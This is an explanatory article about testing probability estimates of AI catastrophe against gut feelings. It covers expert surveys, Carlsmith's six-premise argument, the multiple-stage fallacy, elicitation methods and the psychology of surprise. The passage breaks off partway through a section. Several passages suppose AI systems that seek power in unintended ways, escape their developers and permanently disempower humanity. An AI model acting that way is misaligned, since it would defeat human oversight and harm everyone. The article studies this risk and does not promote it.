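# Using gut reactions to cross-check numerical estimates of AI risk

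## Why people test AI risk numbers against their feelings

A probability of AI catastrophe, which researchers and journalists often shorten to "P(doom)", expresses how strongly a person believes that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control. Published estimates run from practically zero to 99%, and no experiment can show which is right. Many people therefore compare their own estimate with their gut reaction to it, a quick response that comes without explicit reasoning, such as surprise, fear or a sense that the number is absurd. A felt check is any deliberate procedure for making this comparison.

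### What the number means and where it comes from

A probability of AI catastrophe is a credence, which is a person's degree of belief in a claim given what that person knows. It can't describe a long run of trials, as "one in six" does for a die, because the catastrophe could happen at most once. To be consistent, a person's credences that an event will happen and that it won't must add up to 1, and a narrow event can't be given a higher credence than a wider event that includes it. But a single outcome can't refute a credence between 0 and 1. If someone puts AI catastrophe before 2100 at 10% and none occurs, that person had given this outcome a 90% chance. Outcomes can only reveal calibration over many claims. About one in ten of the claims to which a good judge assigns 10% should turn out true.

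People arrive at these probabilities in three ways. The quickest is to type a figure in answer to a survey question. A slower way is to break the catastrophe into a chain of premises, give each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold, and multiply. For example, premises at 50%, 40% and 25% yield 5%. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's calculation is the best-known estimate of this kind. The third way is to reason from analogies. Freitas-Groff (2023) used classes of events that the arrival of human-level AI might resemble, and estimated the chance of extinction by 2070 at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, depending on how he combined and interpreted them.

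The remaining route is an overall estimate, the probability a person settles on after weighing any model alongside everything else they know. Most headline figures are of this kind. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gathers three from people who have worked at leading AI companies. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue intended goals) at Anthropic, put the probability of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% and gave no time horizon. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These figures don't show who is most pessimistic, because each man was describing a different event.

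### Why nobody can settle it with a bet

The usual way to find out a person's credence, and give them a reason to report it honestly, is to offer a bet, but this doesn't work for human extinction. Someone who gives a horse a 10% chance of winning should pay up to £10, but not £11, for a ticket that returns £100 if it wins. A ticket that pays out only after humanity is gone is worthless to its buyer, so nobody should pay anything for it, however likely they think extinction is.

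The parties can try to restructure the bet so that the sceptic pays first, handing over £100 today in return for a larger sum in ten years if the world is still there. If ordinary savings earn 4% a year, £100 grows to £148 over the decade. A borrower with a 1% credence in extinction then breaks even by promising about £150, and a borrower with a 10% credence by promising about £164. The tenfold difference in belief changes the break-even interest rate by only about one percentage point a year, which a lender's ordinary doubts about the borrower could easily obscure.

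Instead of betting, forecasters can score predictions against events. The psychologist Philip Tetlock did this by tying experts' vague predictions to objective measures and deadlines, then waiting. The economist Tim Harford (2026) points out in *The problem with P(doom)* that waiting works poorly when the prediction is that everyone will die. There are also no past cases to check against. Forecasting platforms still host the question, although nobody would be left to score the forecasts if humanity went extinct. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that users of the platform Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% on average in March 2026, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points of that.

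There are partial remedies. Smaller disasters can be observed and may provide evidence about larger ones. Based on this idea, a project whose members include Tetlock has AI forecasters predict harms ranging from a thousand deaths to the loss of a tenth of humanity. A good short-range record might also make a long-range forecast more credible, but the essay *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk forecast?* cites a literature review that found no good data on whether short-range skill carries over.

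The Forecasting Research Institute tried to work around the problem with a four-month tournament in 2022 that brought together specialists and superforecasters, people with proven forecasting records on questions up to about two years ahead. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2025) reports that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near one. Scoring the short-range forecasts will therefore do little to show which side is right. The institute also scored participants on how well they predicted one another's answers, and *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) notes that the best predictors gave lower risks. But that score measures knowledge of other people's opinions, which can be wrong even when everyone agrees.

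### How far apart the estimates lie

The institute's tournament is one of several attempts to collect estimates in bulk. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the largest survey of its kind. The answers date from autumn 2023, 15% of the people contacted took part, and the journal version appeared in 2025. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers over several rounds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports newer figures, which the institute's standing panel gave in May and June 2026.

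Two further groups answered the question as Grace and colleagues had worded it. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put it to 241 AI models from 33 developers. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, polled the audience of a Harvard talk by Soares, who heads an institute that warns of extinction from AI. The events in these studies differ, and the differences matter as much as the figures.

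| Respondents | Event in the question | Deadline | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | Coming advances in AI bring about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| 655 other researchers, same survey | The same event | 100 years | Median 5%, mean 14.4% |
| 661 other researchers, same survey | The same outcome, through "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | Median 10%, mean 19.4% |
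| Tournament participants, 2022 | Human extinction caused by AI | 2100 | Median 3% (AI experts), 0.38% (superforecasters) |
| Expert panel, 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI-related catastrophe killing over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow, 10% if rapid |
| 272 experts, late 2025 (Saeri and colleagues) | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to civilisation, for each of 24 AI risks | Late 2030 | Mean of at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks |
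| 241 language models (Kauk) | Wording of the first row | None | Median 10.0% |
| 89 members of a lecture audience (Kestin and Soares) | Wording of the first row, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded | None | Median 40–60% before the event, 60–80% after |

Even the best-known survey can be summarized with different numbers. Its median of 5% means that half the researchers gave 5% or less, while a minority with very high answers pulled the mean up to 16.2%. Answers to the survey's three wordings of the question were also inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could lead to extinction or disempowerment, so those outcomes cannot be more likely by that route than by all routes combined. Yet the researchers who read the narrower question gave higher answers, in both median and mean. Each person saw only one wording, so nobody contradicted themselves, but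 the result suggests that many respondents came up with a number on the spot. Grace and colleagues treat such framing effects as evidence against the accuracy of the totals, and among the general public the format of the question can shift answers much further.

Superforecasters and specialists still disagree about AI risk after years of argument. During the tournament, neither group changed the other's estimates much, even though participants were paid for persuasive reasoning. A 2023 follow-up, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, brought together people chosen for their disagreement. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 and the sceptical group gave 0.12%, a ratio of more than 160 to 1. Both superforecasters and experts think AI is likely to cause serious harm, but they disagree about whether that harm will grow to threaten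 the whole species. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked in 2026 about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance and the median expert 62%.

Much of the remaining spread in estimates comes from different thresholds for catastrophe. The Delphi experts gave a mean probability of 21.5% for catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 if governments and companies take no new precautions. The institute's panel put the probability of an AI catastrophe by the same year, using its own definition, at 0.08% with slow progress and 1% with rapid progress. These estimates can be consistent because the Delphi threshold of a million deaths is about one eight-hundredth of the panel's, and a large enough financial loss meets the Delphi definition without any deaths.

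The language models' answers vary less than the human researchers' do. The middle 90% lie between 3.5% and 15.8%, against 0% to 70% for the researchers. But this agreement is weak evidence. Kauk thinks the models' answers probably echo their training data, including published expert polls, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Someone who asks a chatbot for a second opinion may therefore be getting the results of those polls again.

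Estimates also change quickly. During the Harvard event, which lasted about an hour, 35 people changed their answer, and 29 of them raised it. Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates most, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs. Hearing arguments can be a good reason to change one's mind, but the poll cannot separate the effect of the arguments from that of the mood in the room.

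*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites estimates ranging from effectively zero, from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99%, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Readers can find a reputable source for almost any number, but they have no settled bets or forecasting scores to help them choose. Checking a figure against their own feelings is easy and takes a minute.

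### Four ways of consulting a feeling

People can check an estimate by imagining the outcome happening and asking whether their surprise would match the probability they gave it. In a premortem, they assume the failure has already happened, write down why, and see whether the explanations come more easily than they would expect from the number. They can also use a reference ladder, which is a list of familiar events with known probabilities. They place AI catastrophe on the list by feel, then compare its position with their original estimate. If a number makes them uneasy, they can ask what the unease is about.

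Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, gave at least a 10% chance that AI could lead to human extinction and called the figure "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* (2026). Someone might say this because 10% seems too high to be true. Nanda stood by the estimate, so he more plausibly meant that the risk is too high to tolerate. Only doubt about the estimate's accuracy would be a reason to revise it.

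### Knowledge, or fear and habit

People who defend checking estimates against feelings argue that feelings reflect knowledge the calculation left out. A model contains only the considerations that somebody thought of and could phrase as premises. Someone who has spent years watching software fail, regulators act late and alarming predictions turn out wrong has absorbed patterns they could not write down. Suppose they multiply the probabilities of five premises and get 0.1%, but notice that a catastrophe would not astonish them. The calculated number is not automatically more reliable, because the probabilities that went into it were guesses too. The conflict is a reason to look for a missing premise or an overconfident one.

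The opposing claim is that feelings about AI catastrophe reflect only fear, comfort and habit. Psychologists call it affective bias when the pleasantness or horror of an outcome distorts a judgement of how likely it is. Comfort can bias a judgement as much as fear can. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) writes that part of him had actively resisted thinking about the subject because a high estimate would have brought moral responsibilities he preferred to avoid. He wondered how he could face his young grandson if he came to believe in a 30% risk and did little about it. He compares this resistance to never opening Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* for fear of having to become a vegetarian. If he had checked a low estimate against his gut in that state, he would have felt reassured whether or not the estimate was accurate.

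Some of the tournament's results fit this darker view. Participants who gave high estimates of AI risk tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons too. This would be expected if temperament determined their estimates, but a shared and reasoned belief that civilisation is fragile would produce the same pattern. Karger and colleagues suggest that forecasters look for confirming evidence more freely when embarrassing feedback is less likely. This is as much a reason to doubt calculation as to doubt feeling, since those forecasters argued at length and in writing.

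The disagreement over whether gut reactions contain knowledge is largely empirical. If they do, hunches should improve on formal estimates in fields where outcomes eventually become known, most reliably among people whose earlier hunches have been corrected. Nobody has ever had a hunch about human extinction corrected, so even if hunches did well in other fields, trusting feelings about AI would still require a further argument.

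## Getting the estimate into a form that can be checked

People can check an estimate against their gut reaction only if both concern the same event and the estimate is in a form they can react to. Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI is a useful worked example because he published every part of his calculation, and other people then put their own figures into the same framework.

### Six premises and a product

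Carlsmith, who worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk, examined one route to disaster, in which people build AI systems that seek power and then lose control of them. These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as hacking or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans and understand what power over people would let them do. He calls them APS systems (advanced, planning and strategically aware).

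His argument has six premises, and he gave each a credence assuming the earlier ones hold. The last column below shows the figures that superforecasters working for the forecasting company Good Judgment gave in 2023, which Carlsmith published in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

| Premise, assuming those above it | Carlsmith | Product so far | Superforecasters |
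|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become possible and affordable to build by 2070 | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% |
| 3. Systems that would seek power in unintended ways, yet look attractive to deploy, are much easier to build than safe ones | 40% | 21% | 58% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% |
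| 5. The problem grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 5% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe, meaning a drastic loss in what humanity's future could be worth | 95% | 5.1% | 40% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and would have added a percentage point or two for similar disasters that don't satisfy every premise. He has since raised his estimate to above 10%. Even in 2021 he admitted that his central estimate varied between about 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and on which considerations he had most in mind.

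He also had two doubts that none of the premises covered. He felt the whole story was "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that his friends and colleagues, most of whom worry about AI, had influenced his judgement. He tried to allow for both doubts when he chose his six numbers. His model-derived estimate therefore already includes a gut reaction, and a reader who lowers it because the story feels too specific may be counting the same feeling twice.

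Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers to assess the same premises. Their overall estimates ranged from 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77%, from Nate Soares. The median of the twelve was just under 3%. But multiplying the reviewers' median answers to the separate premises gives about 9%, and *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, which turns Carlsmith's argument into an interactive calculator, puts the reviewers' median at 9.15%. The result can therefore differ threefold depending on whether one combines the median answers to each premise or takes the median of the overall estimates.

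Most reviewers accepted the product of their premise probabilities as their overall estimate. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, gave an overall estimate of 65%, although his premise probabilities multiply to 44%. The two figures answer slightly different questions, since the overall estimate can include disasters that bypass a premise. Someone checking whether a model has left something out needs to see both figures.

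### Whether multiplying pushes the answer down

Soares thinks the structure of the argument produced much of Carlsmith's answer. In his *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he points out that people who try to look reasonably uncertain will put each step near 50%. Six such steps give 1 in 64, or about 1.5%, and three give 1 in 8, or 12.5%, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two. When Soares made his own estimates, he got 77% with three steps (85%, 95% and 95%) and 69% with six, although he had not changed his mind about AI.

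The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave Trump a 50% chance of clearing each, and arrived at about 2%. Once Trump had cleared four of them, Silver's method implied a 25% chance of clearing the rest, while the probability on prediction markets was 74%. Yudkowsky blames three errors. People fail to imagine how much they would revise their beliefs if the early steps happened. They forget that an outcome can happen without every listed step. And they are reluctant to assign the very high probabilities that later steps often warrant.

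Carlsmith replied that some claims do have many parts, and that multiplying is the right response to them. One example is a prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. He thinks the skill lies in dividing an argument where it naturally divides and making any common cause a separate premise. If Trump's talent as a campaigner would get him past every obstacle, the forecaster should ask about that talent directly. Carlsmith thinks the case for AI catastrophe needs at least three separate claims: that such AI will arrive, that making it safe is hard, and that people will fail. His own three-premise version, at 65%, 35% and 20%, also comes to about 5%. This is weak evidence that the number of steps made no difference, since he was already used to thinking in six steps.

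The second part of the objection is about which side of the argument gets the long list of conditions. Soares describes a case where humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers are competent and careful. If those conditions have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%. Carlsmith answered that humanity might survive without all three, so the argument depends on how likely each condition is to be necessary. The forecaster Eli Lifland, whose own premises multiply to 30%, makes a related complaint in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He says that people who ask whether a particular AI system will take over forget how many developers there will be. He would rather ask how likely the world is to reach a state in which no developer can cause the disaster.

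The superforecasters' answers partly fit the objection. Their median credences multiply to about 0.2%, while their median for all six premises together was 1%. However, the product of a group's medians need not equal the median of its members' products, so some of that gap may come from taking medians. Good Judgment used a better test in its questionnaire, asking each forecaster whether the product differed from the probability they would have given directly. A commenter whose reply was reposted under Yudkowsky's essay disagrees with him, recalling that the best forecasters in the Good Judgement Project, a forecasting competition, used stage-by-stage estimates all the time. Those forecasters could learn from scored questions how confident to be at each stage, but nobody can do that for the later steps of Carlsmith's argument.

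Dividing an argument into more steps probably lowers the final estimate, but is unlikely to explain the whole disagreement. Soares's estimate fell by only eight percentage points when he went from three steps to six. He worries that Carlsmith's credences mostly reflect the multiple-stage fallacy, but he also thinks a gap as wide as 5% to 77% implies significant disagreement about AI itself.

### One probability in several forms

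Most people find very little to react to in a figure of 5%. Carlsmith's result can be expressed in at least four other forms, each making some things easier to judge and others harder.

The most useful change is to assume that APS systems become feasible by 2070. Dividing Carlsmith's 5% by his 65% credence in that premise gives a 7.7% chance of catastrophe by 2070 if it is true. This separates two reassuring thoughts that the original figure combines, that dangerous AI won't arrive by 2070 and that people will manage it if it does. It can also reverse a comparison. The philosopher David Wallace put the overall risk at only 2%, largely because he gave feasibility by 2070 a 10% chance. His remaining premises (he left the sixth blank) multiply to 17%, about twice Carlsmith's equivalent. The difficulty with the conditional form, which Yudkowsky describes, is that people have to react to an imagined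 world and may go on feeling as if they lived in this one. The date of arrival also matters, because the other premises have forty years to come true if the systems appear in 2030 but only one year if they appear in 2069.

Subtracting 7.7% from 100% gives about a 92% chance of no such catastrophe if APS systems become feasible. People can then ask whether they feel that confident. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares, did this with the unconditional estimate, telling Carlsmith that 95% seemed "an awful lot of confidence". Carlsmith took the worry seriously but doubted that it was a strong argument on its own. Almost any low estimate of disaster sounds overconfident when restated this way, even the well-founded belief that no asteroid will destroy civilisation this century. People may also misread the 92% as the chance that things go well. It covers every future without this particular catastrophe,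 and some of those futures are terrible for other reasons, such as human misuse of obedient AI.

A 5% risk is 1 in 20, and a 7.7% risk is about 1 in 13. With the second, a person can picture thirteen equally likely futures and ask whether one ending in disaster seems too many or too few. These forms are less helpful for comparing two estimates, because a larger second number means a smaller risk, and people often misread such ratios.

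Converting the estimate to an annual risk takes more arithmetic. If the risk were the same in each of the 49 years from 2021 to 2070, an annual chance of about 1 in 950 would add up to 5%, because the chance of avoiding a 1-in-950 risk 49 times in a row is about 95%. People can compare an annual figure with the yearly risks they already live with, but this conversion assumes that the risk is constant. If all the danger fell in the last 20 years, the annual chance would be zero until 2050 and about 1 in 390 after that.

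*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of this kind of conversion from aviation. It cites the American aviation regulator's limit for catastrophic failures, which is fewer than one per billion flight hours, and restates it as one every 114,155 aircraft years. The second version is far easier to picture, but it is slightly misleading because it assumes that aircraft fly continuously.

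The complement and the 1-in-N form contain exactly the same information as the percentage, so someone who is comfortable with 5% but alarmed by 1 in 20 is reacting, at least in part, to the wording. The conditional and annual forms add assumptions about when AI arrives and how the danger is spread over time. Someone who accepts 5% by 2070 but not 1 in 950 this year may disagree only with the assumption of a constant rate, which they can change without changing the total.

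### Recording answers in the right order

The first task is to fix the event and the date, because small differences in either can change the answer a lot. The same superforecasters who gave 1% for Carlsmith's six premises by 2070 gave 6% for an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200, assuming that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. One of them gave two sets of answers, for two readings of "strategic awareness", and Carlsmith had to average them. *Alignment report reviewer questions*, the questionnaire sent to the outside reviewers, says that some of its claims are imprecise and asks only for a loose sense of each person's view. One person can work with imprecise claims by interpreting them the same way throughout, but imprecision makes it harder to compare different people's answers. It also makes a gut check unreliable if the number refers to 2070 and the feeling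 to "eventually". The interactive calculator won't catch this mistake, because it multiplies the same way for any date.

Next, a person should write down their gut answer before seeing any calculated one. Once people have seen a figure such as 5%, they find it hard to say what they would have thought without it. The question documents in the 2022 forecasting tournament quoted two well-known estimates, one of them Carlsmith's, and one participant suspected that others had treated these as the pessimistic extreme and been unwilling to go higher. The AI researcher Rohin Shah reports in the Alignment Newsletter that he assigned his own probabilities to Carlsmith's premises without looking at Carlsmith's numbers and got 3%. He then decided he had set the fourth premise too low and moved to about 4%. Because he kept the first answer, readers can see how much he revised it and why. His agreement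 with Carlsmith is still less independent than it looks, because he used the same six premises.

The best evidence on timing complicates this advice, because it favours consulting intuition late. In the 1950s the Israeli army asked the psychologist Daniel Kahneman to replace its recruitment interviews. Trained interviewers had been talking to each recruit for 15 to 20 minutes and forming a general impression, which had little value for predicting who would do well, according to The MIT Press Reader's *When to Consult Your Intuition*. Kahneman had them rate six separate traits instead, using factual questions. The interviewers objected, and he recalls in *Deciding, Fast and Slow with Daniel Kahneman*, an interview with the decision strategist Annie Duke, that one told him, "You are turning us into robots." As a compromise, he let them close their eyes after completing the six ratings and judge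 how good a soldier the recruit would make. Reports on the soldiers' performance some months later showed that this last judgement had predicted it about as well as the average of the six ratings, and had added information that the ratings lacked.

Kahneman later built the same sequence into a procedure for company decisions, which he and two co-authors described in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* in MIT Sloan Management Review. Managers score six or seven attributes one at a time and hold back their overall verdict until the end. The aim, he said in an interview carried by the NZ Herald, "is basically to delay intuition".

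The army result supports making a gut check after careful thought about the parts, but it doesn't transfer easily to AI risk. The new interview differed from the old one in its questions as well as its timing, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the delay. The interviewers also had a real person in front of them, and later performance could show which of their impressions were useful. Kahneman and the psychologist Gary Klein, who had long trusted expert intuition more, agreed in *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009) that the quality of an intuition depends on how predictable the environment is and on the person's chance to learn its regularities. Forecasts of AI catastrophe do badly on both counts. The arithmetic also differs, because averaging six ratings dampens a mistake in any one of them, whereas halving one of Carlsmith's six credences halves the result.

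A person can follow both pieces of advice by giving a gut answer after considering the premises but before multiplying them. They first specify the event and write down an immediate reaction. Next they assign a credence to each premise, estimate the probability of the whole event directly, and only then multiply the credences. They should keep all three figures: the immediate reaction, the informed estimate and the product. If the informed estimate is well above the product, the multiple-stage problem is one likely reason. If the informed estimate is far from the immediate reaction, thinking about the premises has changed the person's mind, and they can ask which premise was responsible.

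### What professional elicitors do

Specialists who interview experts to obtain probabilities for engineers and governments have long used a similar check. In 1975 the decision analysts Carl Spetzler and Carl-Axel Staël von Holstein made verification the last of the interview's five stages. The analyst draws a probability curve from the expert's answers, then asks the expert to choose between bets that should be equally attractive if the curve is right. If the expert clearly prefers one bet, the curve doesn't yet match their belief, and the analyst returns to an earlier stage. Bets on human extinction are worthless because no winner would survive to collect, but the method can still test parts of Carlsmith's argument. For example, the expert could bet on whether AI systems will cause a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, since a winner would normally be able to collect.

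The statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed the Sheffield framework, which applies the idea to groups. Each expert writes down private judgements before any discussion. The group then debates the reasons and agrees on what an impartial observer who had heard the whole debate would believe. A facilitator fits a curve to that answer and reads back values it implies that nobody had stated, such as the level that the quantity has only a 5% chance of exceeding. An expert often objects, and the group adjusts the curve.

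In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts answer privately, see one another's anonymous figures, discuss them, and answer privately again. The facilitator combines the second answers mathematically, so the experts don't have to agree on one. *Improving the Reliability of Judgements* (Wintle, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2022) presents such methods as a remedy for forced consensus and for reliance on a single expert. The second private answer lets people correct a misreading or take up a consideration they had missed, without defending their first figure in public.

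Murray and colleagues adopted this protocol in 2025 for AI risk modelling. They break a scenario such as a cyberattack into the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success at each step and the damage. Experts give a most likely value and a range for each, and a computer simulation combines them. The ranges make a gut check fairer, because a person can check whether their gut answer falls inside the range before worrying that it misses the central figure. They intend the method to cover loss of control over AI, but they have tested it most thoroughly on cyberattacks, where there is some record of harm.

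Further rounds of estimation seem better at removing slips than at resolving disagreements between people who see the world differently. The superforecasters who assessed Carlsmith's premises first worked alone, then challenged one another on a shared platform, and revised their figures in a final round in May 2023. Their estimates still ended up far below his, and he barely moved towards them. Karger and colleagues' tournament ended the same way.

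Someone working alone can imitate the second round by waiting a week and answering again without looking at the first figure. The spread between the answers shows how steady the feeling is. Carlsmith's estimate drifted between 1% and 10%. If someone's judgement varies that much, a mild sense that 5% is too low is no reason to change it, because they might have written 8% on another day.

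## Imagining the event and asking how surprised you would be

A person can test an estimate of the chance of an event by a given date by picturing the event and noticing how surprising it would be. Someone who gives an AI catastrophe by 2070 a 5% chance should expect to be very surprised if it happens and hardly surprised if it doesn't. If they picture the catastrophe and feel little surprise, their feeling doesn't match their estimate. Doctors similarly ask themselves whether they would be surprised if a patient died within a year, and they can later find out whether they were right.

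### How to do it

The person first imagines learning that the catastrophe has happened. Because extinction would leave nobody to learn of it, they may have to imagine a trustworthy message from the future, or the weeks in which people realise they have lost control. They rate their surprise from one to ten, then imagine 2070 passing without such a catastrophe and rate that too. If their estimate is 50%, the two ratings should be about equal. The further the estimate falls below 50%, the wider the gap should be.

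Some people will be surprised both when they imagine an AI catastrophe and when they imagine its absence. An event and its opposite can't both be unlikely, so their credences can't explain both reactions. They have probably pictured one particular happy future, in which AI cures diseases and little goes wrong, instead of considering every future without a catastrophe.

The best-known version of the exercise comes from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR, 2021), which runs workshops on reasoning. Its handbook uses "inner simulator" to mean the stock of experience that lets people catch a falling pen or tell from the way a friend walks into a room that the friend is upset. The inner simulator produces feelings and vivid predictions, whereas deliberate reasoning produces arguments and calculations. One way to consult it is to picture a scene and ask, "How shocked am I?" For example, someone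 who has bought food for a party of 25 can picture ten guests arriving, and then seventy. A later version of the chapter, *Murphyjitsu*, recommends rating surprise from one to ten, so that people learn to notice when it drops from seven to six.

Murphyjitsu applies the question to plans. A person writes down a plan in concrete steps, imagines that months have passed and the plan has failed, and notes how surprised they are. If they aren't completely shocked, they think of a likely cause, add a precaution against it, and imagine failure again, until failure would be a complete shock. CFAR's case for the exercise begins with a study in which 37 psychology students estimated how long their theses would take if everything went as badly as possible. Their average estimate was 48.6 days, but the average thesis took 55.5.

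A forecaster of AI catastrophe has no plan to repair, so only the surprise rating applies, and it has serious limits. CFAR recommends the inner simulator for social judgements, routine tasks and other situations a person has plenty of experience with. Outside those situations it still produces confident answers. *Murphyjitsu* gives the example of drivers who slam on the brakes the first time they skid on ice. CFAR also says that the full technique has strong anecdotal support but no formal research behind it.

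This check is especially difficult to use with small probabilities. CFAR notes that people will donate about the same amount to save 8,000 birds as to save 800,000. If people's feelings barely differ between those numbers, they are unlikely to differ between a risk of 1 in 1,000 and one of 1 in 10,000, since either event would come as a shock. The check should therefore work better on an argument's premises than on the probability obtained by multiplying them. Carlsmith gives most of his premises probabilities between 40% and 80%, which leave more room for a person's surprise to vary than his final 5% does.

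### What surprise responds to

The procedure depends on unlikely events feeling more surprising than likely ones, and there is some evidence that they do. The psychologist Rainer Reisenzein gave people multiple-choice questions, asked how confident they were in each answer, and then told them the correct one. Their surprise closely followed their earlier confidence. But Karl Halvor Teigen and Gideon Keren showed in 2003 that surprise doesn't always match probability, and Maguire, Maguire and Keane (2011) investigated why in *Making Sense of Surprise*. The table gives average ratings from both teams' work, with higher numbers meaning more surprise.

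| Imagined event | Judged probability | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Erik wins a 5,000-metre race after running in a tight bunch with two laps to go | 14.1% | 3.96 out of 5 |
| Erik wins after running second, behind one leader and far ahead of the rest | 37.4% | 4.16 out of 5 |
| It rains tomorrow, in a place where it rains one day a week | 15% | 2.6 out of 7 |
| It rains tomorrow, after a forecast of clear, sunny weather | 16% | 5.2 out of 7 |
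| Something unexpected happens, such as an alarm clock failing to ring | 15.2% | 5.07 out of 7 |
| The same thing happens, together with a cause, such as a power cut | 24.2% | 4.21 out of 7 |

Teigen and Keren explained the race by contrast, meaning that people are surprised when something happens in place of an outcome they strongly expected. Erik is more than twice as likely to win from second place as from the bunch, but to win from second place he has to beat one obvious favourite. In the bunch nobody was the favourite, so his win there doesn't contradict a strong expectation.

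Maguire and colleagues proposed that surprise reflects how hard it is to fit an event into one's picture of a situation. Rain is easy to fit into a place where it rains once a week but hard to fit with a forecast of sunshine, even though people judge it about equally likely in both cases. The researchers had one group of students rate how surprising 32 unexpected outcomes were and another group rate how probable they were. Surprise fell as probability rose, with a correlation of −0.52, so probability accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in surprise. The gap between an outcome's probability and that of the expected alternative predicted surprise less well, with a correlation of 0.30 that could have been due to chance.

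The experiments closely match the felt check because participants rated imagined events. But they were students rating everyday scenes, and some struggled with the probabilities. In the weather experiment, the researchers excluded 23 of the 84 participants, who had put the chance of rain above 20% in a place where it rains one day in seven.

If AI catastrophe works like the scenes in these experiments, it should feel more surprising than its probability warrants. Most people strongly expect ordinary life to continue, and a catastrophe would break that expectation. They might therefore be shocked by an event they would, on reflection, give a 15% chance, so great surprise is poor evidence that its probability is tiny. Calibrating the scale on dice would make the problem worse. A roll of six has a 17% chance but isn't surprising, because people expect a die to land on six now and then. Someone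 could find AI catastrophe far more shocking than a six and still consistently give both the same probability.

Stories have the opposite effect. In the last two rows of the table, people judged an unexpected event more likely and less surprising when it came with a cause, although "the alarm failed and there was a power cut" can't be more probable than "the alarm failed". For the same reason, someone who has just read a detailed account of how an AI system might escape its developers will probably find catastrophe less surprising, even if the account contains no new evidence. It is better to rate one's surprise before reading any scenarios.

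It is less clear whether a person's own stories have this effect. When Maguire and colleagues asked 95 students about unexpected outcomes, the average surprise rating was 3.97 among students who were given a cause and 5.01 among those who were given none. Students who first had to write their own explanation averaged 4.84, which was not reliably different from the group with no explanation. The researchers suggest that a guess leaves the true cause uncertain. Some later experiments found that writing an explanation does reduce surprise, so a forecaster should also rate their surprise before trying to explain a catastrophe.

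Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2018) argue in *Seeing Patterns in Randomness* that an observation is surprising when it undermines the model a person was using to work out probabilities, and that improbability alone is not enough. On this account, a person's surprise at an AI catastrophe would reflect how much of their picture of the world it would overturn. Two people could each give it a 5% probability and differ greatly in their surprise, because one has studied the arguments for years and the other took the figure from a survey.

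Maguire and colleagues also suggest in the 2011 paper that people may often judge how likely something is by asking how surprised they would be, which raises a doubt about what the check adds. Anyone who chose 5% in a survey that way and then checks it against their surprise is consulting the same feeling twice, so the two will naturally agree. The check is more informative for a number calculated from premises, because the calculation and the feeling could differ.

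### Carlsmith's "more than 8% scared"

Carlsmith used a variant of the check that doesn't require picturing the catastrophe. In his 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, he gave an estimate of 5%, which he called "highly-unstable". That estimate implied about 92% confidence that humanity would avoid the catastrophe if the dangerous kind of system became feasible by 2070.

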